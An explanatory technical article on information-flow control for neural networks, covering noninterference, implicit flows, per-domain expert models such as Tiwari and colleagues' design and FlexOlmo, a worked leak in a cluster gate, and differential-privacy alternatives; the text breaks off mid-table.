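# Information-flow control for neural networks: enforcing what a model's outputs may depend on

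## What information-flow control asks, and where information enters a neural network

Information-flow control (IFC) is a branch of computer security that limits which inputs of a system may influence which of its outputs. Access control, by contrast, decides who may open a file but doesn't restrict what happens to the contents afterwards. A payroll program that is allowed to read a salary list can still send the list, or a summary of it, to anyone. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in their survey, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, that to protect a secret fully with access control, administrators would have to give access only to programs that never leak it, and access control offers no way to identify them.

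Most of the theory dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, when the concern was military files and shared mainframes. Neural networks raise similar concerns both in training and in use. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that trains a code-completion model on all its private repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. In an ordinary model, any part of the training data can affect any output, so the model may show an engineer code from a repository they aren't allowed to read. When a model is in use, an assistant that reads its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page receives both as one sequence of text, and the stranger's words can change what the assistant does.

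### Labels and the join

A label marks how secret or how trusted a piece of data is. Two labels, public and secret, are enough for most examples. Armies use four ordered levels, from unclassified to top secret, and a label can also be a set of subjects or of people. A policy defines, for each label, which other labels information may flow to.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the structure an information-flow policy needs in order to be consistent. If a program computes c from a and b, the label of c is the join of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Denning derives this rule from two arguments. First, if a policy allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a, anyone could set b to zero and obtain a, so the result's label must be at least as restrictive as each operand's. Second, the label need not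 be any more restrictive than that. If a and b may each flow into c separately, there is no sense in forbidding their product, because a program could copy each one across and multiply them there. When labels are sets of subject areas, the join is their union. A figure computed from a medical record and a bank statement gets the label {medical, financial} and may flow only to places cleared for both.

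The join never moves downwards. Add one secret number to a thousand public ones and the total is secret.

### Noninterference

Labels express a policy, but checking a system against that policy requires a definition of "flow". *Information Transmission in Computational Systems* (Cohen, 1977) supplied one, called strong dependency. It draws on the idea from information theory that a channel carries information only if varying its input can vary its output. Under this definition, b strongly depends on a if running the same operations from two starting states that differ only in a can produce different final values of b. A system is then secure if it has none of the dependencies that the policy forbids.

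Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the property its present name, noninterference. For a program with public and secret variables the definition runs as follows. Write s₁ ≈ s₂ when two states agree on every public variable. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for all starting states s₁ and s₂:

> if s₁ ≈ s₂, and P takes s₁ to t₁ and s₂ to t₂, then t₁ ≈ t₂.

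The condition is that any two runs with the same permitted inputs must also have the same protected outputs. If there are more than two labels, the condition must hold for each label, with "public" replaced by "at or below this label".

Goguen and Meseguer's version concerns users who send commands to a shared machine, and it deletes commands where Cohen changes values. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from the history leaves the second group's screens unchanged. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, calls this deletion a purge. The two versions are equivalent. Suppose every history looks the same to the second group as its purged form. Two histories that differ only in the first group's commands have the same purged form, so they also look the same to the second group.

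The definition constrains only what an observer can see when the program finishes. A program may copy a secret into a public variable partway through, provided it overwrites the variable before finishing. The definition also ignores runs that never finish, so a program that loops forever whenever a secret is positive satisfies it, even though anyone waiting for the result learns whether the secret is positive. Stricter versions count termination or running time among the outputs. Any claim of noninterference therefore depends on what the observer is assumed to see, and for a hosted language model, someone must decide whether that includes response time.

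Sampled text needs a further change. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a sampler draws one at random, so two runs on the very same input can differ. One repair would be to compare the sets of possible outputs. Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, a set of lecture slides, gives a program that shows why this is too weak. The program draws a number from 0 to 999. If it draws 0, it prints a random bit; otherwise it prints the last bit of a secret number. Both bits can always appear, whatever the secret, and yet the printed bit is the right one 99.95 per cent of the time. For a language model the weak version would be nearly empty, since the usual final step gives every token in the vocabulary some probability above zero. The probabilistic version therefore compares distributions:

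> if s₁ ≈ s₂, then the probability of each public output is the same from s₁ as from s₂.

This also covers an observer who asks the same question thousands of times and counts the answers.

The same condition can be used to protect trusted data from untrusted data. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with the observation that secrecy keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, while integrity keeps it from flowing from the wrong sources. Replacing "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted" in the definition above gives the condition that any two runs with the same trusted inputs produce the same trusted outputs, whatever the untrusted inputs are. Untrusted is the more restricted label here, and the join of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Noninterference does not cover all of integrity, because a program can corrupt its own data through a bug without any outside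 influence. It prevents untrusted inputs from affecting a decision but does not ensure that the decision is good.

### Explicit and implicit flow

The simplest flow is a copy, such as y := x, which puts the value of x in y. Taint tracking follows such flows by labeling data and giving the target of each assignment the join of the labels on the right-hand side. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give two lines of code whose flow it misses. Let x be a secret bit and y a public variable.

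```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

When the program ends, y equals x. But the program only assigns y the constants 1 and 0, which are public, so a tracker that follows copied data labels y public. The secret affects y by determining whether an assignment runs, which is called an implicit flow.

Giving the program's current position a label as well prevents only part of the leak. Every assignment inside the branch, which runs only because of x, would then also pick up x's label. That catches the run in which x is 0. When x is 1, the branch does not execute, so y keeps the value 1 and its public label. Denning reports a program by Fenton, an early designer of such machines, that uses this gap to leak a secret completely. In the program, a is secret, and b and c start out public.

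```
b := false;  c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

| | a is true | a is false |
|---|---|---|
| after the second line | c is false, labelled public | c is true, labelled secret |
| after the third line | b is true, labelled public | b is false, labelled public |

In both runs b ends equal to a, with a public label. The leak always occurs through the branch that did not run, which the tracker could not observe. Denning's solution is to analyse the program beforehand, find every variable that a branch could change, and raise that variable's label whether or not the branch runs. Cohen remarks that under strong dependency such cases "need not be treated specially", because the definition compares two runs rather than looking for a flow within one. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude more generally that confidentiality is a property of the whole set of possible runs. A monitor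 that observes one run at a time is therefore safe only if it makes conservative assumptions about the others.

Pessimistic tracking leads to what the literature calls label creep. If the tracker keeps the position label high after a secret-dependent branch, it labels everything the program writes from then on as secret, and labels never go back down. Analysing the program before it runs is more precise but still overestimates. Cohen gives a pair of operations in which a flows into m only when a switch q is on, and m flows into b only when q is off. Nothing can get from a to b, but a chain of joins still puts a's label on b. Denning and Denning show that such false alarms can't be eliminated entirely, because a procedure able to decide exactly which programs leak would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If all the parts of a program affect one another, a tracker that must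 never miss an influence ends up labelling everything.

Even exact enforcement of noninterference would be too strict for many useful programs. A password checker compares a public guess with a secret password and prints "accept" or "reject". If the guess stays the same but the stored password changes, the output can change, so any working login violates noninterference. The leak is small, since a wrong guess at a four-digit PIN rules out only one of ten thousand possibilities. Declassification is a deliberate, limited release of this kind, which a policy names as an exception to noninterference. Chong's examples include printing the last four digits of a credit card on a receipt and publishing sealed bids after an auction ends. Rushby diagrams a system in which information may pass from Top Secret to Confidential only through a special downgrading component. Endorsement is the equivalent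 for trust. It treats some untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, as when a clerk checks a customer's form and then acts on the figures in it. Goguen and Meseguer were wary of giving such powers to an all-purpose "trusted process" that may break any rule, and wanted a precise policy for each component that crosses a boundary.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. An input enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers, each of which multiplies the list by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear step. Training sets the weights. For each batch of examples the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's predictions were, and then the gradient of the loss: for each weight, the slope with which the loss would change if that weight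 rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

> new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, is e raised to the power of this average, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

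Training data enters the network through these updates, and an example can affect even weights it never updated. For example, a toy network with two weights, u and v, might output u × v and have a loss of ½(uv − 1)² on a public example. The gradient for v is then (uv − 1)u, which is −1 when u = 1 and v = 0. If a secret example comes first and changes only u, from 1 to 2, the gradient for v on the public example becomes −2, and v moves twice as far. So v now depends on the secret example, although that example never updated it. In a real network, each gradient depends on the current values of many other weights, so a careful tracker would soon label every weight with the join of all the training data's labels. That label is correct, but it can't be used to tell one engineer's permitted answers from another's.

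Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron: two or more tables of weights with a nonlinear step between them, applied to each position in the text separately. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each position i computes a score sᵢⱼ for every position j it may look at, normally itself and the ones before it. The layer turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses them to average the value vectors vⱼ that the positions offer:

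> share of j = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)
>
> result at i = Σⱼ (share of j) × vⱼ

These two lines contain both kinds of flow. The vectors vⱼ are the data being copied, and the shares determine how much of each vector is copied. A forbidden token can therefore affect the result through the shares even when its own vector adds nothing. Suppose position i looks at two public tokens with equal scores, so each has a share of one half. Now add a secret token with the same score and a value vector of all zeros. It adds nothing to the sum, but the public shares fall to one third each, and the result shrinks by a third. Generation adds a second route, because the model appends each token it samples to its own input and reads it back at the next step.

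Some transformers replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, which is a set of MLPs side by side with a small gate that picks a few of them for each token, much as an if-statement picks which code to run. Developers usually train the gate and the experts together on all the data. Tiwari and colleagues observe that such a gate leaks information even when the system runs only experts the user may access, because the choice of experts and their weighting can depend on data the user may not see. In designs meant for IFC, an expert is a part of the model that the system can use or leave out and whose weights come from a single body of data.

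These parts can be small. An adapter is a few small layers that developers insert into a finished model and train while the original weights stay frozen. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead corrects an existing table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many. An add-on of this size is small enough that developers can practically train one for each project or client, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

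### Two questions about influence

Information reaches a model's output from its training data, through the weights, and from its input. Each source has its own noninterference condition, and a system can satisfy one but not the other.

May this training data influence the output? Tiwari and colleagues divide the training data D into security domains, parts that each have their own access permission, and give each user a policy a that lists the permitted domains. Write M(D, a, x) for the distribution over outputs when a model trained on D answers the query x for that user. The condition is:

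> for every query x, and all D and D′ that agree on every domain in a: M(D, a, x) = M(D′, a, x).

The two runs here are two complete trainings. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the comparison makes sense only if both runs use the same random draws. Nobody can check the condition by testing, because that would mean retraining the model on every possible content of the closed domains. The condition therefore has to follow from how the system is built.

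May this part of the prompt influence the output? Now the weights stay fixed, and the input splits into a permitted part p and a forbidden part f:

> for all p, f and f′: M(p, f) = M(p, f′).

The protected output may be the whole answer or one feature of it, such as whether the assistant sends an email. Each trial takes only one run of the model, and a single pair of values for the forbidden part f that give different output distributions refutes the condition. Proving the condition by trying every f is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. The condition also forbids the length of f from affecting the protected output, even though a longer f moves later text to new positions.

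A model trained only on public text satisfies the training condition for every user, but it will still repeat a confidential memo that someone pastes into the prompt. Some designers deliberately keep sensitive documents out of training and have a retrieval system look them up when a user asks a question, so that ordinary access control can decide what goes into the prompt. Tiwari and colleagues expect this to complement training on sensitive data rather than replace it, because a model can be trained on far more material than fits in a prompt.

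Both conditions compare whole runs across every allowed change, so they amount to the absence of any causal effect. This makes them much stronger than the common shortcut of using training software to check whether the gradient of an output with respect to an input is zero. An input can influence the output even where the gradient is zero. For example, x² has zero slope at 0, but its value changes as soon as x moves. The shortcut is even less reliable for functions with flat stretches, such as Cohen's example b := a div 20, which divides and drops the remainder. Here b is 0 for every a from 0 to 19, so a small change to a = 3 has no effect, but a = 20 gives a different result. Networks have many such stretches. A common nonlinear step outputs zero for all negative inputs, and a gate that picks the two best experts out of sixteen picks the same two until some score overtakes another, when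 the choice changes abruptly. The slope of that choice is zero almost everywhere, but the choice can still carry a secret, as the skipped branch did in the two-line program.

A nonzero gradient shows that the output depends on the numbers fed in at that point, although with text those numbers encode whole tokens, and a small change to them may not correspond to any token. A zero gradient shows only that the output is flat to first order at one point. The output is independent of the forbidden data if no chain of computation connects them, through either values or choices, because then no change to that data can affect the output.

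## One expert for each body of restricted training data

A company can meet the noninterference condition for training data with ordinary models if it controls who uses each one. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the rule for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data), which is that only people who may read all of the fine-tuning data may use the resulting model. If Alice and Charlie may read the files but Bob may not, Bob may not use the model. The model's label is again a join, because it covers every domain that went into the model.

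The rule is safe, but it requires many models. Users with different permissions need different models, and m security domains allow up to 2ᵐ sets of permissions, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty domains. Training one model per domain requires only fifty models, but then an engineer who works on three projects can use only one project's model at a time. Tiwari and colleagues also train one expert per domain, but for each query they combine several experts, chosen only from the domains the user may access.

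### Isolation, gating and aggregation

The design requires the training program to isolate parameters, so that each domain's data changes only its own expert's weights. Gating, which chooses the experts for a query, and aggregation, which combines those experts' predictions into one output, may use information only from accessible domains.

Isolation is the easiest to arrange. The developers start from a model trained on public data, keep it fixed, and compute each expert from that model and one domain's data. In the two-weight network described earlier, a secret example changed u, and this altered the later update to v. Here no domain can change a weight that another domain's training uses, so a secret example cannot affect another domain's expert in this way. Separate owners could also train experts without pooling their data. Tiwari and colleagues compared five kinds of expert on the five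 largest domains of their text data, from a complete copy of GPT-2 with 117 million weights to a set of adapters with 14.1 million. The complete copy was better by at most 0.1 per cent, so they used adapters.

An ordinary learned router, like the mixture-of-experts gate described earlier, fails the gating requirement. Suppose a user may access experts A and B but not C. The system can delete C's score, but C's training examples also helped set the weights that produce the scores for A and B. Changing C's data might therefore change how the router splits a query between A and B, say from 70/30 to 50/50, which is an implicit flow from C.

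A system that meets all three requirements satisfies noninterference. Its output distribution depends only on the public model, the permitted domains, the user's policy and the query, so two datasets that agree on the permitted domains produce the same output distribution.

The argument covers everything that affects the output, including settings such as the number of experts to use. If a company tunes those settings on all its domains, every user's answers depend slightly on all the data. The guarantee also applies to domains, not individual facts. If someone pastes a restricted function into a shared repository, that repository's expert can reproduce it without violating noninterference, because the definition holds the shared repository's contents fixed.

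### Three ways to choose the experts

Tiwari and colleagues propose one gate for users who can say which domain their query belongs to, and two for users who can't.

When a user labels a query with its domain, the system chooses experts from a table of each expert's perplexity on a little held-out text from each domain, measured in advance. It finds the named domain's row, removes the experts the user may not access, and takes the k best of those that remain. If the user names a forbidden domain, the system aborts the request. Each entry in the table depends on only two domains, the one that supplied the text and the one that trained the expert, so the entries the system uses for this query depend only on permitted data. If the system instead took the three best experts first and then removed the forbidden ones, a user left with one expert would learn that two forbidden domains matched the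 query better than most of the permitted ones.

The pairwise gate works without a label. It uses BERT, an older public model that turns text into vectors, to compute one vector of 768 numbers for each domain and one for the start of the user's text. It then computes the cosine similarity φ between the text's vector and each accessible domain's vector, which is higher the closer their directions are. Because domains with more training data tend to have better experts, the gate adds a bonus:

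> score of domain n = φₙ + λ × (examples in n / examples in all accessible domains)

The denominator must count only examples from accessible domains, because otherwise the size of a domain the user can't access could change which expert ranks first. Suppose λ = 0.4, as in the experiments, and domain A has similarity 0.80 and 1,000 examples, while B has similarity 0.70 and 3,000 examples. B ranks first, with a score of 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00 against 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 for A. If the denominator also counted a forbidden domain with 16,000 examples, A would score 0.82 and B 0.76, and the ranking would reverse.

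A short query may not contain enough text for this gate to identify the right domain. In the tests, 128 tokens were enough for many domains, but a few that resembled others needed as many as 8,000.

The cluster gate is a faster version for very large collections. It groups domain vectors with similar directions in advance. For each query, it finds the nearest group that contains an accessible domain and compares the query only with the accessible domains in that group.

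Once a gate has chosen its experts, the system runs the text through each of them and takes a weighted average of their next-token probabilities. The weights come from Bayes' rule, with every expert equally likely at the start:

> weight of expert j = P(text so far | expert j) / Σᵢ P(text so far | expert i)
>
> probability of a token = Σⱼ (weight of j) × (probability expert j gives the token)

An expert that has predicted the text well so far gets more weight. If one of two experts assigns each token 1.2 times the probability that the other does, then after 20 tokens its likelihood is about 38 times as high, and its weight is 97 per cent. The sums run only over the chosen experts, so the weights carry nothing from forbidden domains as long as the gate chose the experts properly.

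### A leak in the cluster gate

The cluster gate does not satisfy the definition, because its groups come from an earlier step that used every domain's vector, and the gate doesn't recompute them for each user. It does recompute each group's centre, using only the members that the user can access. A centre is normally the average of all the group's members, so a forbidden member could otherwise pull it towards a query or away from it.

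A leak can occur even in a small two-dimensional example, where an angle gives each vector's direction. A user is allowed to access domain A at 0 degrees and domain B at 40 degrees, but not a third domain, C. The query points to 15 degrees. The system sorts the vectors into two groups by putting the closest ones together.

| | C at 100 degrees | C at 50 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Groups formed beforehand | {A, B} and {C} | {A} and {B, C} |
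| Centres recomputed for this user | 20 degrees | 0 and 40 degrees |
| Group nearest to the query | {A, B} | {A} |
| Experts used | A and B | A only |

The user's policy, the query, and the contents of A and B are the same in both columns. Only C changes, yet the system uses different experts, and the output changes whenever A and B predict different tokens. With the same data, the pairwise gate would use A and B in both cases because its choice doesn't depend on C.

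Tracking labels reveals the fault without the need for an example. The grouping is computed from all the domain vectors, so its label is the join of all the domains, and the gate uses the grouping to choose which experts run. The version of the paper published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024 has the same algorithm, and neither its text nor its appendix addresses group membership.

In the example, the user can learn at most whether A and B share a group, and none of C's text, but even that can be informative. Suppose C is a confidential project whose documents gradually come to resemble B's. When C's vector passes 80 degrees, the next regrouping separates A from B, and the same question starts to get a different answer. A user who knows how the system works could infer that a forbidden domain has moved close to one of theirs.

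Most organisations could avoid the problem by using the pairwise gate, which was also more accurate in the experiments, by 3 per cent on text and 9 per cent on Python code. It searched 10,000 domains in 0.16 seconds. Clustering becomes necessary only at a much larger scale. For a million domains, the pairwise gate took 17 seconds, while the cluster gate with 1,000 groups took 0.145 seconds. At that scale, developers could fix a set of reference directions using public text, then assign each domain to the nearest one. A domain's group would then depend only on its own data and public data, although the groups might fit the collection less well.

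Common tests of access control would miss this leak. *AdapterSwap* (2024) describes another system with a separate adapter for each restricted domain. Without the relevant adapter, perplexity on web text rose from 4.2 to 16.1 for the Falcon model and from 1.9 to 28.2 for Mistral. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an auditor can tell from a model's predictions which domain's adapter is active, and reports that the best attacks almost always could. These results are good evidence that the adapters contain the domain knowledge and that the systems switch them correctly. But testing for noninterference requires comparing two systems whose forbidden data differ, which neither paper's test does. For the cluster gate, this comparison would be easy to run by changing C's vector, rerunning the grouping, and checking whether the user's answers change.

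The formal definition in *Permissioned LLMs* is also weaker than noninterference. It allows a response if the model used only weights that the user's permitted domains changed or that belong to no domain. An ordinary model fine-tuned on all the domains would pass, because each permitted domain changed all its weights. The system's protection comes from keeping the adapters separate and choosing them by the user's credentials.

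### What the experts achieved

Tiwari and colleagues tested their design on GPT-2 and OPT, two language models that were modest by the standards of the time. They trained GPT-2 experts on a year of comments from 50 subreddits (Reddit's discussion groups), each with about 19,000 to 500 million tokens. They trained OPT experts on code from 79 repositories in five programming languages. All this material was public, so they simulated access restrictions by drawing 500 random access policies for the text and 790 for the code, covering every possible number of accessible subreddits or repositories.

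The table gives the average reduction in perplexity compared with the same model trained only on public data.

| | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, one domain accessible | 11.5% | |
| Experts, all domains accessible | 38% | 44–62% |
| One model fine-tuned on all domains | 48% | about 75% |

The last row shows the insecure baseline, joint fine-tuning, in which every user benefits from all the data. The experts come closer to it on text than on code. On text, they reduce perplexity to 62 per cent of its original value, compared with 52 per cent for joint fine-tuning, so their perplexity is about a fifth higher. On code, they reduce it to 38 to 56 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent, so their perplexity is roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as high.

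The gain with one accessible domain was small mostly because the test text came from all 50 subreddits, so a single expert was usually tested on text outside its subject. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model on exactly the permitted data for each of 50 policies. These models also did worse with fewer domains. When many domains were accessible, related experts could largely replace a missing one. Removing access to the query's own domain reduced the best improvement by only 8 per cent on text and 4 per cent on Python code. Using every available expert was worse than choosing a few, and giving all 50 equal weight was worst of all.

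With three experts and a larger version of GPT-2, the design added at most 1.9 per cent to the average time and 13 per cent to the memory used on each graphics processor. But the three experts ran in parallel on separate processors, so the total memory was about 3.4 times that of the baseline. The average time includes the initial choice of experts, spread over 1,000 generated tokens. With 10,000 domains, that choice takes about as long as predicting one word, so a user would wait roughly twice as long for the first word and notice little difference afterwards.

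To use fewer processors, the system can average the weights of the chosen experts and run the result as a single expert. This reduced perplexity by at most 29 per cent on the text data, compared with 38 per cent for averaging the predictions. Jayaraman and colleagues found a larger penalty on newer models with seven and eight billion weights. They gave each domain its own LoRA adapter and measured the gap in accuracy between using the right domains' adapters and the wrong ones. On short factual questions that drew on two domains, the gap with Llama 3.1 was 0.59 for an adapter trained on both together. It fell to 0.20 when the system averaged the outputs of two separate adapters inside the network, and to 0.18 when it merged their weights. Averaging inside the network failed badly with more than two domains. Training an adapter for each combination avoids the interference but again requires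 an exponential number of modules, although the researchers expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations than the maximum.

Their comparison did not include Bayesian weighting of complete predictions, so it doesn't show how well that method would work on these models. *AC-LoRA*, another later system, does weight complete predictions, according to how similar each adapter's documents are to the query. It chooses adapters by similarity and permission and needs no trained router. The security argument for separate experts does not depend on the size of the model, but the percentages do, so the GPT-2 results are a poor guide to what a current model would gain.

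### The price of keeping domains apart

Storage grows with the number of domains. An adapter in the GPT-2 experiments has about an eighth as many weights as the model, so 50 domains need about six times as much storage as the model, and 10,000 domains need 141 billion weights. The number of domains can grow quickly, because adding one reader to a folder is enough to make it a separate domain. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't support deep hierarchies of arbitrarily overlapping domains, which large organisations often have.

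A greater drawback is that experts can't learn from one another's data. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) measured this effect with a small language model and about 10,800 recipes, treating ten kinds of dish as ten access levels. On new recipes of the kind it was trained for, a model trained on one level had a perplexity of 27.9, against 15.6 for a model trained on all ten. On other kinds of recipe, the figures were 45.2 and 19.9. A model evidently learns things from pizza recipes that help with other dishes, such as how recipes are laid out.

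Segal and colleagues criticise the expert design for giving up this shared knowledge. The criticism is fair, but it applies to every system that satisfies noninterference, because a system can use the shared knowledge only if its designers accept some influence from forbidden domains. If the emails of a closed department would improve a model's general email style, noninterference rules out that improvement along with the department's secrets. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes building the modules during pretraining, but this does not remove the limit.

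### Allowing a limited influence

Differential privacy is the standard way to bound such an influence. Let P_D(O) be the probability that a system built from dataset D produces an output in the set O. The system is ε-differentially private if, for every O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example:

> P_D(O) ≤ e^ε × P_D′(O)

A small ε means nobody can learn much from the output about whether a particular example was in the data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training.

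Differential privacy limits what any user can learn from each training example, including users authorised to read it. The expert design instead controls access, so authorised users benefit fully from a domain and everyone else gets nothing from it. An authorised user's expert may therefore repeat a document word for word, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

Differential privacy also gives weak protection to a whole domain. The bound for a group of examples is ε multiplied by the size of the group, and the subreddits contained between 3,000 and 900,000 examples. An ε of 8 per example becomes 24,000 for the smallest subreddit, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e²⁴⁰⁰⁰ and so gives no useful guarantee. Reducing that total to 8 would require an ε of about 0.003 per example and far more noise. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning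 GPT-2 with an ε of 8 per example already reduced accuracy by between 1 and 40 per cent. However, they recommend differential privacy where each of millions of users forms a separate domain, because training an expert for each would be too expensive. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it for access control altogether, arguing that a user either has permission or doesn't.

As future work, Tiwari and colleagues suggest a compromise they call ε-noninterference. It keeps the user's access policy a but replaces equal output distributions with a bound. Let P_D(O) now be the probability that the answer to query x under policy a falls in O. The condition is:

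> for every query x, every set of outputs O, and all D and D′ that agree on every domain in a: e^(−ε) ≤ P_D(O) / P_D′(O) ≤ e^ε

Setting ε to zero gives ordinary noninterference. With ε = 0.1, replacing all the forbidden data at once can change the probability of any output by at most about 10 per cent, while the influence of permitted data is not limited. The hope is that allowing forbidden data a small influence would improve answers to queries outside the user's own domains.

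The bound is strict, but it weakens as queries accumulate. Over 100 queries answered with independent random draws, an ε of 0.1 adds up to 10, which allows the probability of a set of answers to change by a factor of about 22,000. The cluster gate reveals little, but it can still violate the bound badly. Suppose expert A gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and expert B gives it 0.5. If B has a weight of 0.3 when the system uses both, the token's probability is about 0.15. If forbidden data moves B to another group, the token's probability falls to 0.0001, a factor of 1,500, so ε would have to be at least 7.3. Tiwari and colleagues leave the design of a system that meets a useful bound to later work.

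Segal and colleagues split the access levels into two halves and train a model on each, so that a secret confined to one half influences only one of the models. To generate text, their system divides each model's token probabilities by their geometric mean to make the models comparable, takes the smaller of the two values for each token, and rescales the results to add up to one. A token becomes likely only if both models give it a relatively high probability. Suppose the vocabulary has 40,000 tokens, and one model gives a secret name a probability of 0.97 and spreads the rest evenly, while the other gives every token the same probability. Plain averaging would give the name a probability of about 0.49, but taking the minimum leaves it close to 1 in 40,000. For users with access to a particular level, the system also fine-tunes the model that was not trained on that level, so that both models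 can give its contents a high probability.

This recovers most of the shared knowledge. On recipes from the user's own level, perplexity was 16.9, close to the 15.6 of the model trained on everything. Segal and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to tell a level's secret ingredients from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect success scores 1. The attack scored 0.81 against the unprotected model and 0.54 against theirs. In a second test, which used film reviews and the names of cast members, the scores were 0.83 and 0.62, so some information still gets through.

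They also prove a bound on how far the combined model can raise any token's probability, relative to other tokens, above its level in either of the two models. The bound depends on how much the two models differ on average and compares the combined model only with those two, whereas ε-noninterference would have to hold for every possible content of the forbidden domains. The protection also depends on how the organisation divides its data. If the same secret appears in both halves, both models can give it a high probability, and taking the minimum does not remove it.

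## FlexOlmo: experts trained by separate data owners

Tiwari and colleagues' design suits an organisation that holds all the restricted data and trains every expert itself. Hospitals, banks and publishers often can't hand their data to anyone, and they may want to withdraw it later, for instance when a licence expires. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model for such owners, in which each owner trains an expert on their own machines and shares only the resulting weights. The design must work without anyone having access to all the datasets together, and removing an owner's module must completely remove that owner's data from the model. The second requirement is close to the noninterference condition for training data.

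### Training beside a frozen public model

FlexOlmo starts with an ordinary transformer with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. A data owner copies the model's MLP layers and places the copy beside the original, making a mixture of two experts, one public and one private. The owner then trains only the private expert and its part of the router on 50 billion tokens of their own data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.

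Each data owner trains its expert alongside a frozen public expert, because experts trained alone diverge and then combine badly. The frozen expert gives them all a common reference point. In a small version with four experts, the merged model's average benchmark score was 46.7. Without this coordinated training it was 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

The router holds one row of 4,096 numbers for each expert. For a token with vector x, the score of expert i is:

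> score of expert i = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

The owner initializes the row rᵢ to the average embedding of 1,000 of their documents, computed with a public embedding model, and trains it together with the expert while the public expert's row stays fixed. This training compares the owner's expert only with the public one, not with other owners' experts, so each private expert also gets a negative bias bᵢ. With this bias, the router selects the expert only for tokens that clearly suit it.

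Merging then requires no training. The developer stacks the rows into one table and puts the experts side by side. To drop an owner, the developer deletes that owner's row and expert. Suppose a token's scores are 2.6 for the math expert, 2.3 for news and 2.0 for the public expert. The router turns these into shares of 44, 32 and 24 per cent. Deleting the news row changes the shares to 65 per cent for math and 35 per cent for public, exactly as if the news owner had never taken part. As with Tiwari and colleagues' gates, the developer must delete the row before the router compares scores.

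### What merging gained

Shi and colleagues used seven datasets to stand in for closed ones: news (158 billion tokens), creative writing (202 billion), educational text (102 billion), code (83 billion), academic papers (59 billion), math (20 billion) and Reddit (10 billion). The router picks four of the eight experts for each token, so only 20 billion of the full model's 37 billion weights are active at a time.

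The table gives average benchmark scores. Router tuning is an optional extra step after the merge.

| | Four experts, 24 tasks | Eight experts, 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| BTX | 40.0 | |
| Model soup, weighted | 42.2 | |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Unrestricted mixture, same computation | 46.3 | |
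| Unrestricted mixture, same data | 51.5 | |

Shi and colleagues compared FlexOlmo with three other ways of combining separately trained models. A model soup averages the models' weights. Branch-Train-Merge averages their predictions, weighted by how well each model fits the text, much as Tiwari and colleagues do. BTX puts the models' MLPs into one mixture, averages the other layers and trains the result further, here on public data only. FlexOlmo beat the best of the three, Branch-Train-Merge, by about 10 per cent. Shi and colleagues put its gain over the public model at 41 per cent, although the averages in their table give 24 to 30 per cent. Most of that gain came from subjects on which the public model was very weak. With all eight experts, the math score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2, while the average on nine multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

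Removing the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news and left its scores on unrelated tasks largely unchanged. Like the earlier tests on adapters, this shows where the useful knowledge is stored but doesn't rule out that the news data still influences the model's outputs.

Full-size experts make the merged model large. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) kept only a low-rank approximation of the difference between each released expert and the public one, as in a LoRA. The model shrank from 33.3 to 10.8 billion weights, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2, though they chose the ranks using the benchmarks they report. Each compressed expert still depends only on its owner's data and public data, so compression does not affect the opt-out.

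### Whether opting out is noninterference

The answer depends on what shaped each component that remains after an owner leaves.

| Component | Data that can affect it | After owner i leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public expert, attention layers, public router row | Public data | Stays, free of i's data |
| Owner i's expert, router row and bias | Public data and i's data | Gone |
| Another owner's expert, router row and bias | Public data and that owner's data | Stays, free of i's data |
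| Every router row, after tuning | All owners' data | Stays, with some influence from i |
| Settings chosen by testing the merged model | All owners' data | Stays, with some influence from i |

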